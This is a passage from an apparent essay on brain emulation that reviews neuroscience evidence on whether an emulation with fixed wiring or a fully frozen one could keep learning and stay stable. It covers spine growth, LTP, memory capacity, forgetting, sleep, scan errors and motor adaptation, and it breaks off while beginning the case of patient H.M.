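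The correlation does not always appear. *Excessive Formation and Stabilization of Dendritic Spine Clusters in the MECP2-Duplication Syndrome* compared 22 normal mice with 17 that had an extra copy of the MECP2 gene. Within each group, neither the formation nor the survival of spines correlated strongly with rotarod performance. Pooling the groups gave a modest correlation between survival and performance. The study suggests that its training was too weak to reveal the correlation within each group.

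Animals seem able to use skills they already have without growing extra connections. Xu and colleagues trained young mice, left them without practice for four months and then tested them as adults. The mice were skilful from the first day, and more practice at the same task caused no extra spine growth. A new task, handling thin pieces of pasta, did cause growth, but about 96% of the surviving spines from the earlier training remained. Yang and colleagues found that mice kept their rotarod skill from youth even though about 30% of their early spines had since disappeared. An emulation with frozen wiring should therefore be able to use the skills present in the scan and have difficulty only with new ones.

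### Early and late LTP

The first changes after learning do not require new connections. In early long-term potentiation (LTP), activity lets calcium into the receiving neuron, where it activates enzymes such as CaMKII. The synapse then gains AMPA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate, so each signal has a greater effect. This takes only minutes because the cell already has the proteins it needs, but early LTP usually fades within a few hours. In late LTP, the activity also switches on genes, and the cell makes new proteins that allow the strengthening to last much longer.

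*The Transcriptional Regulation of Memory* (2016) attributes memory lasting minutes to local changes at synapses, and memory lasting hours to days to gene activity and protein synthesis. Khanal and Hotulainen (2021), in *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases*, describe a current view that long-term memory also requires new connections. The evidence for this view is harder to interpret because neurons use new proteins both to build synapses and to keep existing ones strong.

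A living synapse needs a constant supply of protein. Basu and Lamprecht (2018) note in *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* that most of the proteins involved have a half-life of only hours to days, so a memory that lasts for years must outlive the molecules that first stored it. An emulation would instead store the strength of a synapse as a number, which stays the same until a learning rule changes it. Builders could therefore include the effect of late LTP without simulating any proteins. Even if an animal forgets after a drug stops protein synthesis, a fixed-wiring emulation would not necessarily forget.

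Several experiments interfered with actin, the protein that forms a spine's internal skeleton. Basu and Lamprecht describe studies of the amygdala, a region important for fear learning. Blocking Arp2/3, a group of proteins that makes actin filaments branch, impaired long-term fear memory but not short-term memory. Activating the enzyme Rac1, which also alters actin, or preventing the protein profilin from binding to its partner had the same effect. Researchers usually test short-term memory within a few hours of training and long-term memory a day or more later. A mouse can therefore remember for the first few hours even when its spines cannot change shape normally.

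These results suggest that a fixed-wiring emulation would remember normally for at least a few hours. They are weaker evidence that its memory would fail the next day, because the treatments also stop existing spines from enlarging. Spines enlarge as their synapses strengthen, and a fixed-wiring emulation could still strengthen its synapses.

Existing connections also strengthen during motor learning. *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* (Hosp and Luft, 2011) reviews experiments in which rats learned to reach for food. Connections within the part of the motor cortex that controls the trained paw became stronger. After five days of training, further long-term potentiation (LTP) was harder to induce there, which suggests that learning had used some of the same capacity. Weeks later, the connections were still strong and the capacity for further LTP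 had returned. Learning such movements also requires the motor cortex to make proteins. Stronger connections and new ones probably both contribute to the skill, but these measurements do not separate their effects.

### Preventing the growth

The clearest evidence that memory needs growth over several weeks comes from experiments in which mice learn to fear a place. A mouse that receives electric shocks in a box later freezes when it returns there. Vetere's doctoral thesis, *Neuronal plasticity of hippocampal and cortical circuitry modulates the formation and extinction*, includes a 2009 study by Restivo and colleagues that counted spines after this training. A day after the shocks, mice had extra spines in the hippocampus but not in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. After 36 days, the pattern had reversed. On one set of branches in the cingulate cortex,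 the shocked mice had 16.7 spines per 20 micrometres, compared with 14.4 in mice that had visited the box without being shocked.

Restivo and colleagues then damaged the hippocampus in other mice. Damage immediately after training impaired memory 36 days later and prevented the spine growth in the cingulate cortex. Damage 24 days after training did neither. The hippocampus was therefore needed at some point in the first 24 days, but the experiment cannot show whether memory failed because the cortical spines were missing or because the damage erased the memory from the hippocampus before the cortex could take it over.

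In *Spine growth in the anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for the consolidation*, Vetere and colleagues (2011) tested whether memory depends on the new spines themselves by raising the activity of MEF2, a protein that controls other genes and restrains spine growth. Raising it in the cingulate cortex during a critical period after training prevented both the growth and later memory of the box. Raising it after that period, when the memory was already established, did not.

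Extra MEF2 has similar effects in other brain regions. In the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, it prevented mice from growing spines during learning and from forming memories of places. In the amygdala, it disrupted the formation of fear memories. But mice with extra MEF2 could form memories again when researchers interfered with the removal of AMPA receptors from their synapses. MEF2 may therefore damage memory partly by weakening existing synapses. A fixed-wiring emulation could avoid this weakening, so freezing the wiring would probably impair memory less than extra MEF2 does.

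Learning does not simply improve with the number of synapses. Mice without MEF2C, one member of the MEF2 family, have more excitatory synapses than normal but learn worse. An overactive form of MEF2C reduced the number of excitatory synapses without affecting learning or memory in the tests used. Which connections form, and when, probably matters more than how many there are.

Mice without the protein β-adducin provide a more specific test, because they have trouble completing new synapses. *Learning-related feedforward inhibitory connectivity growth required for memory precision* (Ruediger et al., 2011) examines fibres in the hippocampus that normally grow extra contacts onto inhibitory neurons after learning. The added inhibition limits how many neurons respond when the animal recalls the memory. Without β-adducin, the extra contacts did not grow, and the mice could still learn but had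 less precise memories. Restoring the protein in those fibres alone restored both the growth and the precision, so the imprecision did not come from the protein's absence elsewhere in the brain.

Bednarek and Caroni (2011), in *β-Adducin is required for stable assembly of new synapses and improved memory upon environmental enrichment*, housed mice in cages with more to explore, which normally improves memory. Mice without the protein β-adducin grew additional spines there but did not build stable synapses on them, and their long-term memory was impaired. Returning the protein to certain neurons of the hippocampus restored both synapse building and learning.

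Unlike the MEF2 results, the β-adducin results are compatible with lasting memory without much new wiring. A fixed-wiring emulation of a mouse might remember a shock the next day but not reliably distinguish the box where it happened from a similar one. A person with a comparable fault might remember a conversation but confuse it with another. However, both studies concern particular connections in the hippocampus, and the mice could still rewire other parts of their brains.

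### Undoing a change after learning

Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) let mice learn and then reversed some of the resulting growth, rather than preventing it. As *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* explains, they targeted a light-sensitive form of Rac1 to spines in the motor cortex that had recently formed or enlarged during rotarod training. Blue light then shrank or eliminated those spines, and the mice lost the skill. Basu and Lamprecht report that this worked a day after training, so the mice were already relying on the altered spines by then.

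This is strong evidence that the skill needed changes at particular synapses, because the treatment targeted the spines that had changed. It is much weaker evidence about frozen wiring, because the light affected both new spines and old ones that had become larger. An emulation with LTP could reproduce the enlargement of an old synapse by increasing its strength. The result would therefore rule out a fully frozen emulation that learned in the same way as the mouse, but it does not show whether an emulation with only its wiring fixed could acquire the skill. To find out, researchers would have to remove only the new spines.

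Basu and Lamprecht describe another experiment, in which mice learned to prefer a place where they had received methamphetamine. Two days later, researchers infused the amygdala with a substance that prevents actin filaments from forming properly. The trained mice lost the preference and some of their spines, while untrained mice lost no spines. The memory still depended on continuing repair at two days, but the treatment could again have harmed old synapses as well as new ones.

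In *Stepwise synaptic plasticity events drive the early phase of memory consolidation*, Goto and colleagues (2021) used light to erase LTP from a chosen period while sparing LTP from other times. They found three stages in the first two days. LTP in the hippocampus around the time of learning tied the memory to a particular place. During sleep later that day, more LTP there organised the neurons into groups that fired together. On the second day, the memory needed LTP in the anterior cingulate cortex during sleep to become more stable.

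The cortex therefore begins to contribute within two days, well before the 36-day point at which Restivo and colleagues found extra spines there. At this early stage it may need stronger synapses rather than new ones. A fixed-wiring emulation could in principle go through all three stages if its builders had accurate rules for LTP and included sleep, but a fully frozen emulation could not go through any of them.

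### When strengthening fails but the memory can be recovered

The usual account is that a new memory is lost if synapses do not strengthen after learning. *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (Ryan et al., 2015) complicates this account. The researchers labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. They then gave some of the mice a drug that stops protein synthesis. In untreated mice, the labelled neurons, known as engram cells, gained stronger synapses and more spines. In treated mice, these cells gained neither, and the mice did not freeze when they returned to the place. But the treated mice did freeze when the researchers activated their engram cells with light.

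So the animals had kept something that normal reminders could no longer retrieve. Ryan and colleagues found that engram cells in different brain regions were still preferentially connected to one another. They proposed that this pattern of connections stores the information, while stronger synapses make it accessible.

The implications for an emulation with frozen wiring depend on how the mice stored the memory. If learning merely selected neurons that were already connected, the information would be in wiring that existed before the event, which an emulation would also have. If the mice quickly formed a few new connections without making new proteins, a frozen emulation would lack the connections that store the memory. In either case, a fully frozen emulation could not strengthen its synapses, so ordinary reminders would probably fail. Activating the right neurons from outside would be technically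 easy in a computer model, but someone would have to know which ones they were.

Uytiepo and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct connections between two parts of the hippocampus after learning. They compared neurons that had been active during learning with others. The active neurons had expanded their connections through boutons that contact several spines at once, whether or not the receiving neurons had been active too. They showed no strong preference for connecting to one another.

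This makes the simplest version of Ryan and colleagues' proposal harder to apply throughout the hippocampus, though it doesn't refute their work, which used different methods and examined different pathways. It also casts doubt on the idea that each memory is a set of new links between neurons that fired together. But extra contacts did form, which could not happen with fixed wiring. Uytiepo and colleagues did not prevent them from forming, so they could not tell whether the mice needed them.

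In the prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, cells may join a memory long before they help recall it. Neurons active there during fear training became active again when mice returned to the box where they were trained on day 13, but not on day 2. Between day 2 and day 12, these neurons gained spines. Learning seems to have marked the cells on the first day, and their connections then matured over nearly two weeks. A fixed-wiring emulation might also mark the right cells and strengthen their existing synapses, but it is unknown whether those synapses would be enough for the cortex to recall the memory.

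### A timeline for an emulation

The experiments suggest different timelines for the two kinds of frozen emulation. The entries for the fixed-wiring emulation depend on its rules for LTP being accurate, and those entries become less certain further down the table.

| Time since learning | What happens in a mouse | Fixed-wiring emulation | Fully frozen emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | Existing synapses strengthen and the first new spines appear | Probably remembers normally | Can keep the item only in activity and short-term plasticity |
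| Hours | Early LTP gives way to late LTP, and more spines form | Probably still remembers normally | Forgets unless activity keeps the item going |
| One to two days | Memory relies on strengthened synapses and perhaps on new ones | May have less precise memories and learn some skills more slowly | Has no lasting memory |
| One to five weeks | Cortical neurons gain spines, and old fear memories depend less on the hippocampus | May fail to establish the memory in the cortex | Has no lasting memory |

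The hippocampus may not be able to make up for a failure in the cortex. In Restivo and colleagues' experiment, the extra spines in the hippocampus had disappeared after 36 days. Perhaps strengthened synapses there could store a memory for longer if the cortex never took it over, but the mouse experiments did not test this. Even if a memory remained, it could lose its detail, and the emulation might then perform well on a simple test but badly in ordinary work.

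None of these experiments stopped new connections throughout a brain while leaving changes in the strength of existing ones intact. They blocked growth in one place, disturbed both kinds of change or removed a protein with several functions. Freezing only one region lets the rest of the brain compensate, so an emulation with all its wiring fixed might do worse than these mice. But it might also do better, because a drug or missing protein can disrupt the upkeep of old synapses, which the emulation would preserve perfectly.

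### From mice to people

Mice and people share much of the chemistry of LTP, and learning changes the human cortex too. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* (Kogan, Lu and Zuo, 2023) compares the evidence. Four weeks of practice at touching the thumb with the fingers of the left hand thickened part of the cortex that represents those fingers. When right-handed people practised writing with their left hand, their grey matter grew in volume during the first four weeks, then partly or completely returned to its earlier level. This resembles the growth and later removal of spines in mice, but brain scanners cannot detect spines, and other tissue changes could produce the same signal.

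People also have a period in which new skills are vulnerable to disruption. Kogan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants practised fast finger movements. Magnetic pulses to the motor cortex then disrupted what they had just learned, but not their basic movements or their ability to learn again. This is evidence that the motor cortex helps stabilise a skill early on, but it doesn't show whether the brain was using stronger synapses or new connections.

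The motor cortex may matter less once a skill has been learned. Rats with damage to the motor cortex could not learn to press a lever twice with the right timing, but rats that had learned the sequence before similar damage could still perform it. Spine growth in the motor cortex might therefore matter for learning some skills but not for using them later. More dexterous tasks, such as reaching through a narrow gap, still need the motor cortex after they are learned.

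Some parts of the brain also rewire faster than others. Khanal and Hotulainen cite an estimate that about 40% of spines on some neurons in the mouse hippocampus turn over within four days, while 70–80% of those in the adult neocortex are stable. If human brains are similar, a frozen emulation's wiring would diverge from a living person's fastest in the hippocampus, which people need to remember new events. Nobody has filmed spines in a living person, so the human rates are unknown.

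Most of the filming in mice covers the outermost branches of one type of neuron, because the microscopes could not see much deeper. Many of the mice were only a month old, when the brain is still removing large numbers of connections, although Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that learning increased spine growth in adults too. The mice learned to reach for seeds, balance on rods and fear a box, so the experiments do not directly measure how long a person with fixed wiring could remember a conversation, learn a colleague's name or follow a project from one week to the next.

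## How long could an emulation learn and stay stable without new connections?

The animal experiments did not isolate the effect of fixed wiring, so estimates of how long a fixed-wiring emulation could keep learning come mostly from calculations and simulated networks much smaller than a brain. Such an emulation might run out of room for new memories, or store them only by damaging old ones. Its activity might also become unstable, and it might never learn to control a new body properly.

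### How the choice of connections stores information

Suppose a neuron could receive synapses from any of 100 others but receives them from only 10. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10, so specifying one takes about 44 bits (2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion). The choice therefore stores about 4.4 bits per synapse, even if all the synapses have the same strength.

With larger numbers of neurons, the result depends only on the fraction f of possible synapses that exist. The choice then holds H(f)/f bits per existing synapse, where

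H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

H(f) is the average information at each place where a synapse could be, so H(f)/f is the average information per actual synapse. If f is 0.1, H(f) is 0.469 and each synapse's location stores about 4.7 bits. If f is 0.2, H(f) is 0.722 and each location stores about 3.6 bits. A value of 0.1 is reasonable for a small column of cortex with 100,000 neurons, which has about 10 billion ordered pairs of neurons and roughly a billion synapses.

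The formula assumes that every arrangement is equally likely, that the brain can reach all of them, and that the locations are independent of one another. Real wiring is more regular, so the formula gives upper limits. A fixed-wiring emulation would keep the information its wiring held when the brain was scanned, but it could not store any more there.

### How much synaptic strengths can store

Anything new the emulation learned would have to be stored in the strengths of its existing synapses. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates how many different strengths a synapse can have, using tiny pieces of rat hippocampus. The researchers looked for pairs of synapses that connected the same sending neuron to the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any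 difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

In 17 such pairs, the two spines were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8%. The largest spines in the main sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With 8% variation, that range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main sample with a different method and found 24 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. They had only 10 pairs, so the estimate of 24 has a standard error of about 5.

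On these figures, fixing the wiring would remove about half of the room for new information. But the figures include every state that an outside observer could distinguish, while a brain has to retrieve its memories through its own activity. In *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) calculated how much information a simple memory network can both store and retrieve. With fixed wiring and a learning rule that strengthens synapses between neurons active together, the limit is less than one bit per synapse, even if the strengths are infinitely precise. Networks that can also move their synapses to useful places can store and retrieve much more per synapse.

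If brains resemble these networks, fixing the wiring would remove most of the usable capacity, and storing each connection's strength to more decimal places would not restore it. Some anatomical evidence suggests that brains do store information in the choice of connections. Stepanyants's *Has the Brain Maximized its Information Storage Capacity?* found that sending and receiving branches in rodent cortex take up close to the shares of volume that would maximise storage by rearranging spines. But brains could have those proportions for other reasons. Methods for measuring the information held in connections are also at an early stage. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) proposes a framework on the grounds that none existed.

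### How much a person learns

Even a fraction of a bit per synapse adds up to far more than a person seems to learn. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments with text, pictures, words and music to estimate how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he often compared the test scores of people who had studied the material with those of people who had not, then divided the information gained by the study time. He found that people remembered close to two bits per second for every kind of material, or about a billion bits in a lifetime.

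At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day learns about 115,000 bits a day and 42 million a year. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If every bit occupied 10,000 synapses, a year's learning would use less than half a percent of the total.

Landauer's estimate is rough. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) note in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that it drew a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied. They estimate that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about English, nearly all of it the meanings of words. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the total flow of information through human behaviour is about 10 bits per second. Someone who remembered all of it would store about 210 million bits a year, which would use 2% of the brain's synapses on the same assumption.

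These figures probably leave out a lot of motor learning. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the 10-bit-per-second limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Still, the total number of synapses is unlikely to limit an emulation that runs for a year.

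### Why spare capacity may not be enough

A brain with plenty of storage capacity can still lack the particular synapses that a memory needs. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly reorganised the wiring of their visual cortex. By their calculation, the kittens had to learn only about two bits, because only the range of angles they saw had changed. The number of bits learned is therefore a poor guide to how much rewiring the learning involves.

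Knoblauch and colleagues measure this problem with what they call effectual connectivity. Of the synapses a memory needs, it is the fraction that exist and have been strengthened. Suppose a memory would work best with 1,000 particular synapses, and one in ten possible synapses exists. About 100 of the 1,000 will be there, and LTP can strengthen them quickly. A fixed-wiring emulation can't add to those 100, but in the model of a living brain, new synapses then appear at random and repeated activity keeps the useful ones while the rest disappear, so the number rises well above 100.

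The emulation might work around this by spreading the memory over a larger group of neurons, which would have more existing synapses among them. But larger groups overlap more, so the network can store fewer memories before they interfere with each other.

An emulation could also link two neurons indirectly, through a third. In the earlier example, neuron A responded to a bell and had no synapse onto neuron B, which responded to food. If both are in a column of 100,000 neurons, and any neuron connects to any other with a probability of 0.1, about 1,000 neurons receive a synapse from A and also have one onto B (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). A fixed-wiring emulation could therefore nearly always link two neighbouring neurons. But each intermediate neuron also belongs to many other routes, so strengthening its synapses would affect other memories. Neurons in distant parts of the brain connect much more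 sparsely, so they have fewer indirect routes between them.

The loss might be detectable through the spacing effect, which is people's tendency to remember more from several short study sessions than from one long session of the same total length. Knoblauch and colleagues reproduced the effect in the same model by rehearsing memories either for 20 time steps in a row or in four separate groups of five. Spacing worked better because useful synapses had time to grow during the breaks. If synapse growth is also the main cause in people, a fixed-wiring emulation should gain much less from spacing its practice than the original person did. The difference should be smaller if the effect has other proposed causes that don't involve new synapses.

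### Overwriting old memories

When a network stores new memories in the same synapses as old ones, it can lose the old ones. Knoblauch and colleagues simulated two connected groups of 1,000 neurons each and gave the network 25 blocks of memories, one after another. With fixed wiring, the network recalled them well until it approached its storage limit, and then it could no longer recall even the early ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

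With rewiring, the early memories survived, but the network gradually became worse at storing new ones because fewer synapses were still free to move. The fixed network received 12 memories in each block and the rewiring network only four, so the comparison shows how each network fails but not how much sooner fixed wiring would cause problems.

The fixed network also could not weaken a synapse once it had strengthened it, whereas a fixed-wiring emulation could do so through long-term depression. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains that new memories automatically overwrite old ones in networks where synapses can weaken and have only a limited range of strengths. This forgetting is gradual. If each new memory resets a random 1% of the synapses that an old one uses, half of the old trace is gone after 69 new memories. At 0.1%, losing half takes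 693 new memories, but each memory starts out weaker.

An emulation that stored 100 such memories a day in one group of synapses would pass the first of those points in less than a day and the second in a week. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real brain spreads its memories over many groups and rehearses the important ones. Even so, forgetting could become a problem long before the brain as a whole was full, especially in the hippocampus, where memories of new events begin.

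The memories at risk of being overwritten include those the person had before the scan, although a fully frozen emulation would never overwrite any. In living brains, synapses on larger spines are more stable, according to Fauth and colleagues, which gives well-established memories some protection. Builders could copy this by making strong synapses harder to change, but this would leave fewer synapses free for new learning.

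### Silent synapses as spare connections

Vardalaki and colleagues found silent synapses in adult mice. These might give a fixed-wiring emulation a reserve of unused connections, since LTP can switch them on. Until that happens, they lack AMPA receptors, so a signal through them has an effect only if the receiving neuron is already active. *Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex* notes that the filopodia carrying these synapses occur in both the deep and upper layers of the visual cortex.

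If silent synapses make up 30% of all protrusions, there are about 43 of them for every 100 working synapses. Switching one on or leaving it off stores at most one bit, so silent synapses add at most 0.43 bits per working synapse, much less than the 4.7 bits that a free choice of location could provide. They also help only where they already exist. If working synapses join 10% of neuron pairs and silent ones join a random 4.3%, switching on a silent synapse could make only about one in 20 of the missing connections.

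The reserve may be much smaller. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found only 5 filopodia per millimetre of branch in the visual cortex of adult mice, compared with 690 synapses. At that density, only about one in 1,200 missing connections would have a spare. However, the count included only protrusions that lacked a synapse's usual receiving structure, so it may have left out many that Vardalaki and colleagues would include.

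A living brain can grow new filopodia to replace those it has used. An emulation with fixed wiring can't, but it could reuse a synapse by reducing its strength to zero and later strengthening it for another memory. Its reserve would then run out only if it needed to keep all its new memories.

### Would the network remain stable?

LTP tends to reinforce itself, as does a rule that adds synapses wherever two neurons fire together. If LTP raised strengths by 1% an hour, they would double in about three days. Homeostatic plasticity brings a neuron's activity back towards its usual level. In one form, called synaptic scaling, a neuron that has been too active for a long time reduces all its excitatory inputs by the same proportion. Inputs of 2, 4 and 6 millivolts might become 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The ratios between them stay the same, so the neuron can keep much of what it has learned.

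Brains also stabilise themselves by rewiring. Fauth and colleagues cite experiments in which neurons grew extra spines after losing their usual input, for instance when researchers trimmed an animal's whiskers or damaged its retina. A fixed-wiring emulation could use scaling instead, but scaling can only adjust the inputs a neuron still has.

The emulation's stabilizing mechanisms would also need to act quickly enough. In *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (2017), Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli point out that simulated networks with LTP-like rules need a correction within seconds or minutes to remain stable, while the synaptic scaling measured in experiments takes hours or days. Real brains presumably have faster safeguards that nobody has fully identified. Without them, a fixed-wiring emulation might have a seizure soon after it began to learn.

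A fully frozen emulation has no such feedback, because its connection strengths never change. It could still have seizures if the scan made excitation too strong or inhibition too weak, but they would probably start early, because nothing in it apart from its ongoing activity builds up for longer than a few minutes. An unusual input might still cause trouble after weeks of normal running, as flashing lights can in some people with epilepsy. Even so, several hours of varied testing would predict the later behavior of a fully frozen emulation much better than that of one that learns.

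An emulation can be stable without doing exactly what the original brain would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between the emulation and the brain grow until their activity no longer matches. They ask only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same random disturbances.

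Frozen wiring would be steadier than a living brain in one respect, because its connections wouldn't change in the background. In *Inhibitory connectivity defines the realm of excitatory plasticity*, Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein discuss experiments in which excitatory connections changed substantially without any learning. In their model of the cortex, activity survives these changes because it depends more on inhibitory connections, provided that excitation and inhibition stay in balance. If the model is right, an emulation would also tolerate mistakes in its excitatory wiring better than mistakes in its inhibitory wiring.

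### Would it need to sleep?

Sleep may be one way a brain keeps its synapses from becoming too strong. In their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that learning strengthens synapses overall during the day, which uses energy and space and leaves less room for further learning, and that sleep then weakens most of them.

De Vivo and colleagues tested whether synapses shrink during sleep in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017) by measuring 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area of contact between the two neurons at a synapse was about 18% smaller in mice that had slept than in mice that had been awake. The largest synapses did not shrink, so sleep might spare the strongest memories. Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so the team had to compare different mice and could not watch the same synapses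 shrink.

Other experiments suggest that sleep doesn't always weaken synapses. Cary and Turrigiano (2021), in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states during the critical period in rats*, measured synapse strength directly in young rats and found no general weakening after periods spent mostly asleep. The previous section also described mice that grew spines during sleep after training, and mice whose new memories depended on LTP during sleep. A brain might weaken most synapses and strengthen a few in the same night. Fauth and colleagues describe a similar process, in which replaying the day's activity stabilises useful synapses and sleep weakens or removes unrelated ones. But the results in young rats are hard to reconcile with the idea that weakening synapses is a basic function of sleep at every age.

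If the hypothesis is right, a fully frozen emulation would not need sleep for this purpose, because being awake would not strengthen its synapses. It might still become sleepy if its builders modelled the build-up of chemicals such as adenosine, which accumulate in the brain during waking hours and partly cause tiredness. They could perhaps keep these chemicals at their morning level for the whole run. Nobody knows whether the emulation would then stay alert, since no living brain has ever been awake without its synapses changing.

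A fixed-wiring emulation would have a greater need for sleep. If an 18% reduction at night exactly offsets the day's growth, synapses must grow by about 22% during the day. Without that reduction, they would quadruple in size in a week, although their growth would presumably slow as they approached their maximum. This hardly matters if the emulation runs for only a day. For longer runs, the builders could reduce all the synaptic strengths directly instead of simulating sleep, but the emulation would then miss the replay and LTP that help stabilise new memories.

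### Correcting errors in the scan

A living brain can compensate for small faults, but a fully frozen emulation would keep every fault it started with. Random errors are less serious than systematic ones because they largely cancel out. If 100 equally strong synapses are active at once, and the scan gets each strength wrong by a random 30% or so, the error in their combined effect is about 3%. But if the scan makes every excitatory synapse 10% too strong, their combined effect is also 10% too strong.

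Builders could correct such errors before freezing the emulation. For instance, they could apply synaptic scaling until every neuron fired at its normal rate, and then switch scaling off. A scan of dead tissue does not record those rates, so builders would probably have to use averages for each type of neuron. This might prevent seizures, but it would not recover a memory that depended on synapse strengths the scan had misread.

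### Learning to use a new body

An emulation would also have to control a simulated or robotic body with signals its brain had learned to send to a different one. Sandberg and Bostrom give particular attention to the spinal cord, which has its own circuits for reflexes, standing and stepping. Some of these circuits change with experience, so if technicians scan only the brain, the emulation loses the part of the person's learned body control that was stored in the cord.

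A standard model of a spinal cord might work if the cord and the brain could adapt to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom think this could take months of experienced time, as rehabilitation does after an injury, with the body practically paralysed in the meantime. They do not expect the paralysis to threaten the person's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were, but it would make the emulation much less useful. A fully frozen emulation could not adapt to the cord. Scanning the person's own cord would be better and would add little work, because the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons.

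The senses raise the same problem. Zheng and Meister note that about a million fibres leave each eye. A simulated eye would have to activate each fibre much as the person's own retina did.

Smaller mismatches are easier to correct. People who wear prism glasses that shift their view to one side miss when they first throw at a target, but they usually become accurate again within a few dozen throws. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the opposite direction, so they have learned something beyond a conscious decision to aim differently. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting adaptive processes with different timescales underlie short-term motor learning*, studied a similar kind of learning in people who moved a robotic handle that pushed their hand off course. They explained the results with two processes that run at the same time:

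fast = 0.59 × previous fast + 0.21 × error

slow = 0.992 × previous slow + 0.02 × error

The error is the part of the push the person has not yet corrected, so it starts at 1 and equals 1 − (fast + slow) after that. The fast process loses 41% of its value with every movement. The slow process learns a tenth as fast but loses less than 1% per movement.

| Movements made | Correction with both processes | Correction with the fast process alone |
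| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 21% |
| 5 | 39% | 34% |
| 20 | 49% | 34% |
| 100 | 70% | 34% |

The model does not specify the physical basis of either process. If the fast one depends on neural activity or short-term plasticity and the slow one on lasting changes in strength, a fully frozen emulation would correct about a third of the error and then stop improving. It could also deliberately aim to one side once it noticed that it was missing the target. A fixed-wiring emulation would probably adapt as people do over the first hour, since this kind of learning is too quick to rely much on new synapses. It is less certain whether it could master a completely different body, because the mice in the experiments took days to learn motor skills and grew new spines as they learned.

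Builders could avoid some of this by adjusting the software that translates the brain's signals into movements until the person's usual commands had their usual effects. They could also let a fixed-wiring emulation practise with its new body for several weeks, save the result and begin every fully frozen run from that saved state. Each copy would start with the new skills, but without any older memories that the practice had overwritten.

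## What could H.M. still do, and what had he lost?

The closest human evidence about frozen emulations comes from people who stopped forming lasting memories after an injury, an illness or an operation. The most closely studied of them is Henry Molaison, known until his death in 2008 as H.M. He had minor epileptic seizures from age 10 and major ones from his mid-teens. By 27 he was having about one major seizure a week despite heavy medication, and he could no longer work.

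On 1 September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville tried to treat H.M.'s epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner sides of both temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) calls the operation "frankly experimental". The epilepsy improved, and *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that over the next 14 years H.M. had a major seizure only about once every two or three years. But he no longer recognised the hospital staff or knew the way to the bathroom, and he remembered very little of what happened to him from then on.

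### What the operation destroyed

Scoville meant to remove tissue as far back as 8 centimetres from the tips of the temporal lobes. He and the psychologist Brenda Milner inferred that H.M. had lost the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on both sides, along with the amygdala. They compared him with nine other patients, most of whom had undergone similar or smaller operations for psychosis. Two of the nine were as forgetful as H.M. One of them, a doctor with an IQ of 122, drew a dog and an elephant and did not recognise his own drawings half an hour later. A patient who had lost only the area around the amygdala on both sides had an excellent memory. Scoville and Milner therefore attributed the memory loss to damage to the hippocampus and the cortex beside it.

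Nobody could measure the damage precisely while H.M. was alive. After his death, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues froze his brain and photographed its surface 2,401 times as they sliced through it (*Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, 2014). The damage extended only about 5.5 centimetres from the tip of the left temporal lobe and 4.4 from the tip of the right. Roughly 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus remained on each side, and its cells looked healthy. But H.M. had lost nearly all of his entorhinal cortex, the strip of tissue through which most information from the rest of the cortex reaches the hippocampus. About 2% was left on one side and 6.5% on the other.

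Annese and colleagues think disconnecting the hippocampus in this way probably harmed H.M.'s memory more than removing the front of it did. They also found a small scar in his left frontal lobe, which Scoville may have made while lifting the lobe out of the way. H.M.'s cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, had shrunk, probably because he took the epilepsy drug phenytoin for decades. Some of his weaknesses may therefore have had nothing to do with memory.

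### Thinking and conversation

H.M.'s IQ was 104 shortly before the operation, 112 in 1955 and 118 in 1962. The average is 100. The improvement probably came from having fewer small seizures. Before the operation, he sometimes had a dozen during a two-hour test. On a memory scale that also has an average of 100, he scored 67 in 1955 and 64 in 1962.

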